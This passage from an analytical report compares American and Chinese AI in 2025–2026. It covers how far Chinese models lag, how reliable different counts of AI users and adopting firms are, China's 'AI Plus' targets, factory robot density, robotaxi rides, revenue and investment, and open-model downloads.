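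A stronger American model that stays private means Chinese companies have further to go, but it doesn't change how long ago America reached their current level. In a forum exchange, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one person put the lag below two months because Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, had slightly surpassed Opus 4.6, from February. Another replied that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, which made the true gap about six months. The reply is right that America was further ahead than the public scores showed. But the first person was measuring how long a Chinese company took to match Opus 4.6, and Mythos doesn't change that.

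A small public lag can therefore be misleading. If American companies don't release their best models, Chinese companies can catch up with everything on sale while falling further behind the best American models. Epoch AI says its four-month figure may be too low because of unreleased models and because open models do worse on private tests. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi accepts a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 only after excluding the Mythos class of models and dating everything by public release.

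Chinese companies may also hold models back. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. Outsiders don't know how long either side usually delays releases, so the size of the correction is uncertain. scaling01 thinks American companies probably wait longer on average because they do more safety testing before a release.

### Is CAISI a fair judge?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI likely has a political agenda. It also notes that the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also restricts Chinese companies' access to American AI chips. Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench to check the result.

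It isn't obvious which answer the department would want, though, since a long lag suggests that the restrictions are working, while a short one could justify tightening them. CAISI also made deliberate bias less likely by committing to its benchmarks before seeing the results, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check its setup. It also reported findings that favour China, including that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

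The gap is also large on security puzzles that CAISI describes as public, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, estimated a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks without using CAISI's results.

A better criticism is that CAISI gave each of its five subjects equal weight in the May evaluation, even though security and abstract reasoning had only one test each. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on those two tests, which together made up two fifths of the result. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the security test from a subset of the tasks. It also limited how much text a model could produce on some tasks, which may hurt Chinese models because they tend to use more text to reach an answer.

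The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body outside the United States, provides a useful check on CAISI's estimate. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore at the high end of the credible estimates for spring 2026, but not an outlier. The British figures are also better evidence of a narrowing gap than Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages, because they measure the gap in time.

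### The lag by type of task

The size of the gap varies widely by task. GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems, and a year behind on SimpleBench, a test of common sense that uses trick questions, according to Hindustan Times. Yet it beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on a test of office work that Artificial Analysis released after GLM-5.2 came out. Z.ai could not have trained on that test, so the result is the best evidence against the idea that Chinese models do well only on familiar questions.

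| Type of task | Chinese model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Designing websites (Arena votes) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | None |
| Office work | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Less than two months |
| Unusual machine-learning problems | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Seven months |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | More than seven months |
| Common-sense trick questions | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | One year |

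The gap between the two countries is also wider on long computer tasks than on the general indexes. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only three points behind Claude Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder test of such tasks, it scored 28.3% to Claude Opus 5's 42.7%, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.3's predecessor scored 4.6%, so Z.ai was improving very quickly from a low base.

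The most recent estimate is for cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, November 2026) used a version of Epoch AI's index made up of security tests and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware presents this as a gap in intelligence generally, although the tests covered only security, and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to chips and to American models' outputs.

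## How many people and firms use AI

Microsoft estimates that 16.3% of working-age people in China used generative AI in the second half of 2025. China's official count for December 2025 is 602 million users, or 42.8% of the whole population. Both figures are adoption rates, the percentage of a given group that uses AI under a given definition of use. China is far behind the United States by Microsoft's estimate but might be level or ahead by the official count.

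### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product during the period. Because Microsoft can't observe most of these people directly, it scales up anonymised usage data from more than a billion Windows devices to each country's population, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

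| Period | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% | 17.8% |

The American rate had reached 33.0% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*, and the world rate had reached 18.8%, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United States ranked 24th in the world in the second half of 2025 and has since risen to 21st.

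Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the calculation:

1. Find the share of Windows users who visit AI services such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. That threshold covers everything the person does, not just AI, and one visit to any of 19 AI tools makes someone a user, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe*.
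2. In countries where unusually few people agree to share their data, mix the result with the world average. If the sharing rate is half the average, the two count equally.
3. Multiply by a measure of how many people have a desktop computer or tablet.
4. Estimate phone users from the ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic in the country, add them, and subtract the people who probably use AI on both.

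The fourth step matters most for China. Suppose 10% of people in a country use AI on a computer, and phones and computers carry equal amounts of internet traffic. Microsoft would assume that 10% also use AI on a phone, subtract 1% for people who use it on both, and arrive at 19%. If 40% actually used AI on their phones, the true total would be 46%, but Microsoft couldn't tell from the Windows data. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily check the assumption that AI use splits between phones and computers as other internet use does.

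In the third step, Microsoft rescales the number of computers per person so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and the country at the 90th percentile gets 1. This keeps a few countries with many computers from distorting the results, but it makes the final percentage partly an index, so multiplying it by a population gives only a rough number of people.

Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft's data also have limited coverage in Russia, Iran and "partly China", and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats the warning beside its chart. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* reports that the estimates only partly capture Apple devices, which probably lowers the American figure more than the Chinese one.

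### China's official count

China's official figures on generative AI use come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which has surveyed internet use since 1997 and publishes the results twice a year (CNNIC, *第54次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告*, 2024). Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) gives 515 million users for June 2025, 266 million more than six months earlier. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives 602 million for December 2025.

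The newest figure, from a separate report by CNNIC's policy institute, is more than 700 million users, or over 50%, for the first half of 2026. 王 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, describes it as an estimate.

These percentages are shares of the whole population, but news reports often get this wrong. TechNode (2025) described the 36.5% for June 2025 as a share of internet users, but 515 million people is 36.5% of China's population of 1.41 billion and about 46% of its internet users. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* makes a similar mistake with the 2026 report, presenting the 76% of AI users who ask AI questions as 76% of internet users.

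China has about 970 million people aged 15 to 64, so Microsoft's estimate of 16.3% implies about 158 million users, roughly a quarter of the official count of 602 million. The table adds a third source, the Chinese app-tracking company QuestMobile. The last column assumes that every user is between 15 and 64, so its figures for the two official counts and QuestMobile are upper limits.

| Source | Date | Users in China | Share of whole population | Share of people aged 15–64, at most |
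|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Second half of 2025 | About 158 million | 11% | 16% |
| CNNIC | December 2025 | 602 million | 43% | 62% |
| QuestMobile | May 2026 | 499 million | 36% | 51% |
| CNNIC | Mid-2026 | Over 700 million | 50% | 72% |

Users under 15 or over 64 can't fully explain the difference between Microsoft's estimate and CNNIC's official count. About 435 million people in China are in those age groups. Even if all of them used AI, CNNIC's count would still include 167 million users aged 15 to 64, slightly more than Microsoft's estimate.

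### Why the two counts are so far apart

Phones are probably the biggest reason why Microsoft's estimate, which implies about 160 million AI users in China, is lower than app-tracking figures. TechNode (2026) reports QuestMobile's finding that China's standalone AI apps had 499 million monthly users in May 2026. The most popular, Doubao, had 382 million, more than twice Microsoft's implied total for all AI tools. Tracking companies can count someone with two phones twice, but they would have to count each person about three times on average to explain the whole gap.

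Microsoft's data also miss the growth. QuestMobile's total rose by 85% in the year to May 2026, while Microsoft's rate for China rose from 15.4% in the first half of 2025 to 16.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Over the same period, Microsoft's rate rose from 15.6% to 19.1% in Brazil and from 16.7% to 20.1% in Mexico. It is much more likely that the boom in Chinese AI apps took place on devices Microsoft can't see than that China was one of the slowest adopters in the world during that boom.

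A third clue is that Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market. In QuestMobile's figures for the following May, Doubao has nearly three times as many users as DeepSeek, and Alibaba's Qwen also has more. The market may have changed a lot in between, but one would also expect a figure like 89% if Microsoft mainly counts people who visit DeepSeek's website from a Windows computer.

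AI built into other products widens the gap further. QuestMobile separately counts AI plugins and the assistants that phone makers install, so they are not part of its 499 million. CNNIC's 700 million might include people who only use these, since Xinhua lists search and smart devices among the common uses. Someone who reads an AI-written answer at the top of search results has used generative AI in some sense, but may not say so in a survey.

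User counts also depend on the period they cover. QuestMobile counts people who used an app in a given month. CNNIC has traditionally defined an internet user as anyone aged six or over who went online in the previous six months. If it counts AI users the same way, someone who asked a chatbot a single question in January would still be a user in June. CNNIC's announcements don't define a user of generative AI, so it isn't possible to say how many of the 700 million are occasional users.

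Microsoft's first figures differ from the official count partly because of when the data were collected. The 15.4% drew on data going back to late 2024, when the official count was only 249 million. Timing explains little of the gap in Microsoft's later figures, because the official count was between 515 and 602 million throughout the second half of 2025, at least three times Microsoft's.

Microsoft's figure for China is therefore almost certainly much too low. The official count is harder to judge because it comes from a government that wants AI to spread, but QuestMobile's app data make a total of several hundred million quite plausible. For the number of regular users, 500 million is a better guess than 160 million or 700 million.

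### American surveys, and rates against headcounts

Microsoft's figure for the United States also looks low. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reports that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, about twice Microsoft's estimate for the period. The share had risen ten percentage points in a year. Their survey is more comparable to the Chinese count than the Pew Research Center survey that Misra and colleagues mention, in which 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The Pew survey dates from early 2024 and covers only one product.

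The American lead almost disappears when survey results are compared for both countries. China's official count of 515 million users in June 2025 is equivalent to at most 53% of its people aged 15 to 64, or 48% if a tenth of the users were outside that age range. The United States was then probably ahead by a few percentage points, rather than by the ratio of 1.7 to 1 in Microsoft's figures.

China may have caught up since. If a tenth of users are again outside the age range, 700 million users would mean that 65% of working-age people use AI. American use would be at about the same level if it grew by another ten percentage points in the year to August 2026. The figures are too close to show which country is ahead, particularly because the two surveys use different questions and the Chinese one may include people who have hardly used AI.

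China has more AI users than the United States on every measure. Microsoft estimates that 28.3% of people in the United States aged 15 to 64 used AI in the second half of 2025. That is about 62 million of about 220 million people, compared with 158 million users in China. China's official count of AI users is higher still, and exceeds the entire US population.

Having many users benefits a company that earns money from each one or learns from their conversations. The rate of use is a better guide to how far AI has changed ordinary life and work, since a country with four times as many people will usually have more users of anything.

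Neither measure shows how much people use AI. A programmer who gives an AI agent a full day's work and a pensioner who asks for a recipe once a month both count as one user. QuestMobile's users opened AI apps an average of 93 times in the month and spent 183 minutes on them, about two minutes at a time. According to CNNIC figures in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (郑, 2026), 76.0% of users ask AI questions, 47.8% use it to process images or video, 37.6% to process text, and 32.5% for work summaries, meeting notes or slides.

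### How many American firms use AI

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI depend on how the firms are weighted, even within one country. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, about 18% of businesses were using AI around the end of 2025. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%.

The weighted figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, if nine firms have ten employees each, one has 110, and only the large one uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI, but the figure weighted by employment is 55%. This doesn't mean that 55% of workers use AI, because the large firm might use it only in its accounts department.

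A survey's wording can affect its results as much as its weighting. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and the rate rose to about 17%. The two versions were only a few weeks apart, which is too little time for actual use to have grown that much.

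Misra and colleagues cite a much higher figure from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed executives and managers and found that 78% of companies used AI in at least one business function in 2024. That survey is worldwide, so it isn't strictly comparable with the Census Bureau's, but the main difference is surely who answers. The Census Bureau draws a sample that represents American businesses, most of which are small, such as restaurants, building firms and dentists. Consultancies mostly hear from larger companies whose managers are interested enough in AI to fill in a questionnaire about it.

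### How many Chinese firms use AI

China Daily's *AI powering China's industrial evolution* reports that the share of Chinese industrial enterprises using large models and AI agents rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in one year. It attributes the figures to International Data Corporation (IDC), an American market research company, but doesn't give IDC's sample or the question it asked. The figures have circulated without these details.

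A second pair of numbers from IDC casts doubt on the first. China Daily (2025) reports that the share of enterprises using the technology in several areas of their operations rose from 1.7% to 35%. Even if every firm in the original 9.6% had expanded to several areas by 2025, the remaining 25.4 percentage points would have to come from firms that had no large models or agents a year earlier. Two thirds of all new adopters would then have gone from no use to use across several areas within a year, in factories, where new software usually has to work with old machines and old data. A change in IDC's sample or question more likely explains much of the rise.

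Official figures make the 47.5% look even less representative. Just over 30% of larger manufacturers, which Chinese statistics define as those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), used AI in June 2026, according to CNNIC figures cited by 郑. This rate should be higher than IDC's because it covers AI of every kind and is a year more recent. It is lower probably because IDC surveyed bigger or more digitally advanced firms.

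Other numbers that appear in discussions of Chinese industry measure something else entirely:

- CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reports that 89.6% of major industrial firms had carried out digital upgrades by December 2025. A factory can digitise its machines without using AI.
- The consultancy Sinolytics reports that the "share of AI in manufacturing" rose from 19.9% in 2024 to 25.9% in 2025, citing a Chinese government research institute. It adds that manufacturing is still behind research and marketing. The figure is therefore probably the share of AI projects that involve production as opposed to other parts of a business, and not the share of manufacturers that use AI.
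- China Daily (2025) reports the consultancy Accenture's finding that 46% of the Chinese companies it surveyed use generative AI "at scale". Like McKinsey's 78%, this describes the companies that a consultancy surveys.

| Rate | Date | Which firms | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | End of 2025 | American businesses of all sizes | AI in any business function |
| 32% | End of 2025 | The same, weighted by employment | AI in any business function |
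| Over 30% | June 2026 | Larger Chinese manufacturers | Any AI technology |
| 46% | 2025 | Chinese companies surveyed by Accenture | Generative AI "at scale" |
| 47.5% | 2025 | Chinese industrial enterprises in IDC's data | Large models and AI agents |
| 78% | 2024 | Companies worldwide surveyed by McKinsey | AI in at least one function |

China's 30% and America's 18% don't establish which country's firms use AI more, because the Chinese figure leaves out small firms, which use AI less, and every industry except manufacturing. The employment-weighted American rate of 32% is slightly more comparable because it gives more weight to large firms, but it still includes hospitals, shops and banks. Together, these figures make it unlikely that half of Chinese industry uses large models while less than a fifth of American business uses any AI.

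### What China's "AI Plus" policy counts

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through six areas: science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The policy's main target is for new kinds of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The State Council wants China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

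The policy doesn't specify whether the 70% target refers to people, households, firms or devices. The policy's examples of smart devices include AI phones and computers, internet-connected cars, smart home equipment and wearables. A phone maker could help meet the target by adding an assistant to millions of phones in a software update, even if their owners never open it.

CNNIC's latest report is similarly loose about what counts as AI-driven consumption. 郑 includes the 38.7% of internet users who had bought smart hardware online in the past six months. Of all internet users, 18.2% had bought products such as phones and tablets, and most of them would presumably have replaced their old device anyway.

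A later plan for manufacturing, which CSET translated, has more concrete targets for 2027:

- deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing
- specialised models for every industrial sector
- 1,000 high-level industrial AI agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical application scenarios

Officials can check these targets by counting, but the targets mostly cover what has been built rather than how many firms use it. A thousand agents could run in a thousand factories or in a hundred thousand. The 500 scenarios are examples for other firms to copy, and that target is met once the examples exist and officials have promoted them, even if few firms copy them.

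The plan's target is 100 high-quality datasets in industry by 2027, but 郑 reports that China already has more than 120,000 high-quality datasets across all fields. Industry surely accounts for more than one in a thousand of them, so "high-quality" must have a very different meaning in the plan than it does for CNNIC.

The policy may still be effective. Targets guide what local governments fund, and a ministry that pays for 500 good examples may help thousands of firms. But officials whose careers depend on a penetration rate have a reason to define it generously, so future Chinese adoption figures will need more checking against private data such as QuestMobile's.

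### Does China invent better than it spreads technology?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that it does. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) and the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding starts from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that can improve work in almost every industry. The argument runs roughly as follows:

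1. A general-purpose technology makes a country much richer only once it has spread across many industries, which typically takes decades.
2. That spread depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on a large number of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs.
3. Analysts who look at papers, patents and leading companies therefore overrate countries that invent well but spread inventions badly.
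4. China is one of those countries, so the usual indicators exaggerate its long-term power.

Ding uses the United States and the Soviet Union as historical examples. In the late 19th century, the United States trailed Europe in much of science but spread new machinery through its economy faster, and overtook Europe. The Soviet Union did impressive science after the Second World War, but its economy stagnated, partly because factories were slow to adopt new methods.

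To measure the gap, Ding took the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of countries on dozens of indicators, and separated the indicators of creating technology (innovation) from those of spreading it (diffusion). In the 2020 data, China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for diffusion. For AI, Ding counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, as a sign of how widely a country can train AI engineers. The United States had 159 and China had 29. Ding also compared cloud computing, which more than 85% of American firms used in 2018, about twice the Chinese rate. Firms usually reach AI models through the cloud, so a firm without it will find them harder to adopt.

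The figures for individual users fit Ding's argument only if Microsoft's estimate for China is right, and it probably isn't. Even if it is, China's use isn't unusually low for its income. Misra and colleagues found that AI use rises closely with national income (a rank correlation of 0.83), and China's rate of 15.4% in the first half of 2025 was close to those of Brazil and Mexico, which have similar incomes. The clearest mismatch between invention and use in Microsoft's data is in the United States, which builds most of the leading models but has a lower rate of use than its income would predict.

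Chatbots are a poor test of Ding's theory. A free phone app needs no engineers to install it, and China took up consumer apps such as mobile payments very quickly while its firms were slow to adopt cloud computing. Fast and productive adoption by ordinary firms would count against the theory. The official figure of just over 30% among larger manufacturers is respectable, but it excludes small firms, where a shortage of engineers would hurt most. Sinolytics says the main obstacle in Chinese industry used to be access to models and is now getting measurable value from AI, because data is poor and AI is difficult to connect to existing systems. That is close to what Ding would predict, though American firms complain of much the same problems.

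Ding's count of universities is probably the most out-of-date part of his evidence. Digital Science counted 156 Chinese institutions, and although its standard of quality was lower than Ding's, a number that large means AI expertise in China probably extends well beyond a few dozen campuses. China's rise at NeurIPS since 2019 also supports this. If the spread of a technology like AI depends on wide training, as Ding argues, then China's position has improved since he measured it, though the effect on firms may take years to appear.

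The diffusion deficit argument is still plausible for Chinese businesses but weak for Chinese consumers. A survey asking a representative sample of Chinese firms, including small ones, the Census Bureau's question about AI use would test the argument far better than any existing figures.

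## Robots, robotaxis, revenue and models used abroad

Companies and regulators keep records of robots, taxi rides, sales and downloads, so these figures are easier to check than survey answers about AI use. China has a wide lead in factory robots and a narrow one in downloads of open-weight models. The United States leads in driverless taxis, revenue and private investment.

### Factory robots

Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, which was 59% of the total and about nine times the almost 38,500 installed in the United States.

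But China also has nine or ten times as many factory workers. The usual way to adjust for this is robot density, the number of robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) reports a density of 323 for the United States and 193 for China in 2025, ranking them 8th and 19th in the world.

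Older articles often put China ahead of the United States in robot density because the International Federation of Robotics' *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* reported 470 robots per 10,000 workers in China in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States. The federation based China's figure on a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million, according to Metalworking News' *China overtakes Germany and Japan in robot density*. The federation later switched to updated data from China's statistics bureau and put China's density at 166 for 2024.

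The blogger ameliakmichael shows in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* how to calculate the workforce behind a robot density figure from the number of robots. For 2024, dividing 2,027,000 robots by 166 robots per 10,000 workers gives about 122 million workers, more than three times the old workforce number. The federation also says that China's density rose by 17% in 2024, so the revised figure for 2023 must be about 142 rather than 470.

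Based on these workforce figures, China installed about 29 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2025, and the United States installed about 30. But robot density grew by 16% in China and only 5% in the United States, presumably because more of the new American robots replaced old ones. At those growth rates, China's density would catch up with the American density in about five years.

Robot counts don't show how many factories use AI, because most industrial robots are programmable arms that repeat the same movements. An engineer sets the path for a weld, and the arm follows it thousands of times. Car factories have worked this way for decades, and carmakers were still China's second-largest buyers in 2025, with 78,900 robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). Some newer robots use cameras and trained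 software to pick up parts that lie in different positions, but the federation's releases don't include a count of them.

The robot count also excludes factory AI that isn't part of a robot. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a factory in Guangdong that uses AI and camera data to improve quality inspection. The system cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saves more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

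### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are much better evidence of AI in use, because they have to recognise pedestrians, predict what other drivers will do and choose a path. The largest American service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its closest Chinese counterpart is Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu.

The best comparison of robotaxi rides is from early 2026. Baidu's Apollo Go reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, averaging about 246,000 a week and peaking at over 350,000 in March. Earlier in the year, Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo therefore provided perhaps 1.4 times as many weekly rides as Apollo Go did at its peak.

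On the last day of that quarter, over a hundred Apollo Go cars froze on the streets of Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. Fortune (2026) reports that China suspended new permits nationwide a few weeks later, which stopped every robotaxi company from adding cars, starting new tests or entering new cities. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the government was issuing permits again by late July.

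Apollo Go stopped taking passengers anywhere in Wuhan on 1 April and resumed service in three districts around the start of August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), which attributes the stoppage to a failure in the company's cloud system. A single fault of this kind can stop a whole fleet, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

Baidu didn't report total rides in its second- and third-quarter results. It reported that driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in the third quarter, but it may have chosen that city because rides there were growing quickly. The missing total suggests, but doesn't prove, that rides fell after March.

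American figures have a partial outside check because California's regulator collects them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the regulator's data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That is about as many weekly rides in one state as Apollo Go provided everywhere in its best reported week.

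Waymo and Baidu's Apollo Go can be compared by distance using figures from after March. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (436 million kilometres) without a driver and was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). In its second-quarter results, published in August, Baidu (2026) reported over 350 million autonomous kilometres for Apollo Go, of which over 240 million were fully driverless. The rest had a person on board to take over if necessary. Waymo leads by about 1.8 to 1 on driverless distance, though the gap looks much smaller if Apollo Go's supervised kilometres are included.

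| Measure | Waymo | Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per week, early 2026 | Over 500,000 | Over 350,000 at the March peak |
| Total driverless distance, mid-2026 | 436 million km | Over 240 million km |
| Distance per quarter, mid-2026 | About 80 million km, all driverless | About 34 million km, possibly not all driverless |
| Cities, autumn 2026 | 14 | 30, including test sites |

Total distance, though, includes miles driven without a passenger. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty, because the cars have to drive to the next customer or a charger. There is no equivalent figure for Apollo Go, whose share of empty miles may be higher or lower.

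The city counts are even harder to compare. Waymo's service covered 14 cities in September, after it began gradually opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Baidu (2026) gives Apollo Go a "global footprint" of 30 cities in October but describes only testing in London and Hong Kong.

China has a lead in robotaxis abroad. Apollo Go runs a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet in the third quarter. El Español expects Waymo to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

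These figures are for individual companies rather than whole countries. Apollo Go is China's largest operator, but it competes with WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. To match Waymo's quarterly distance, the other Chinese companies would need to drive about 46 million kilometres between them, more than Apollo Go drives. They could do so if several of them are nearly as large as Apollo Go. Waymo's lead over Apollo Go is well established, but an American lead over China as a whole is only likely.

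### Revenue and investment

Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue that year was more than $20 billion, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, which overstates full-year revenue for a fast-growing company. But even if OpenAI's full-year revenue were only half that figure, it would be nearly 100 times Z.ai's.

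Large technology companies earn most of China's AI revenue, so Z.ai does not represent the country as a whole. Baidu's AI cloud business, which rents out computing power and access to models, had revenue of 8.2 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. That was 94% more than a year earlier but less than the 8.8 billion yuan of the first quarter. This business is better compared with the cloud divisions of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are also far larger than the small American startups comparable to Z.ai.

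Baidu's accounts also show that "AI revenue" can be defined broadly. Its "AI-powered business" brought in 13.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, including 2.4 billion from advertising that Baidu classifies as AI-native. Revenue from AI applications, the category closest to chatbot subscriptions, was flat at 2.6 billion. Total company revenue fell 1% as sales in the older businesses shrank.

The gap in private investment is smaller than the one between OpenAI and Z.ai. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures cover money that investors put into private companies, but leave out most of what established companies spend from their own profits, such as the cost of training Alibaba's Qwen models or building a Google data centre.

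Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America had estimated Chinese spending at up to $98 billion.

| Money in 2025 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
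| Capital spending, Bloomberg Intelligence | At least $350 billion | Under $40 billion | About 9 to 1 |
| Capital spending, with Bank of America's figure for China | At least $350 billion | Up to $98 billion | About 4 to 1 |

The last ratio is the roughest, because Bank of America may have counted more Chinese organisations than Bloomberg Intelligence did. The rows also overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. For example, if an investor gives OpenAI $1 billion and OpenAI pays it to Microsoft for computing power, Microsoft can spend the same money on a data centre.

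Private investment figures also leave out much of the public money that Chinese government "guidance funds" invest in companies officials want to develop. Local governments help in ways that no investment total would capture. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and that the government subsidises what customers pay to use models.

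Not all of this money buys useful capacity. By one estimate that Luong cites, companies were using only 20% to 30% of the data-centre capacity in those three regions. Including state funds would narrow the American lead in investment but is very unlikely to reverse it. To close the gap in private investment, state funds would have had to put in more than $270 billion in 2025, nearly three times Bank of America's estimate of all Chinese AI capital spending.

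### Why Chinese companies give models away

Low sales at home help explain why so many Chinese developers release open-weight models. Luong notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, so a developer gives up less revenue by letting people download its model. A popular release also makes a young company known to investors, customers and possible recruits. MiniMax, a Shanghai startup with widely downloaded models, raised $619 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

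Chip shortages also favor open models. A company can build on a competitor's open model instead of paying to train one from scratch, and others can serve the finished model to customers on their own computers. The government has its own reason to encourage open models, since Chinese firms that use domestic ones depend less on American suppliers. Luong leaves open whether the strategy is a real preference or a response to necessity. The commercial motives seem sufficient for a startup, though state support probably makes the choice easier.

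Chinese developers had released 337 open models by 2025, still fewer than the 622 from American developers, according to Epoch AI data that Luong analysed. Chinese officials claimed 1,509 in July 2025. Luong warns that some counts treat every modified version as a new model, which can inflate a country's total.

### What a download counts

The model-sharing website Hugging Face counts a download whenever software requests certain files from a model's page, so the count doesn't show how many people use the model. A company's test system can add 20 downloads a day by fetching the same model 20 times. A company that fetches the model once and copies it to its own servers would add only one download, even if it used the model to answer a million customers.

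*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) uses Hugging Face's records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones, with about 17% of downloads in the final year against just under 16%. Most of the rest went to models from other countries, individuals and community groups. Many of these models have no clear nationality, and assigning them to countries could easily change the lead of about one percentage point.

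Other data suggest that China's lead then grew. Luong reports that seven of the ten most downloaded models in late 2025 were Chinese. A ByteDance model that writes captions for videos ranked first. Few people have a personal use for such a model, so most of its downloads probably come from automated systems that fetch it repeatedly.

Derivatives are somewhat better evidence, because someone has to modify a model and upload the result. By the end of 2025, people had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than for any Western model family. But a derivative may be a serious product or a compressed copy made in an afternoon.

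Hugging Face is a reasonable place to look for model use outside China, since China restricts access to it and Alibaba runs an alternative called ModelScope. For the same reasons, it misses much of the use inside China.

### American companies that use Chinese models

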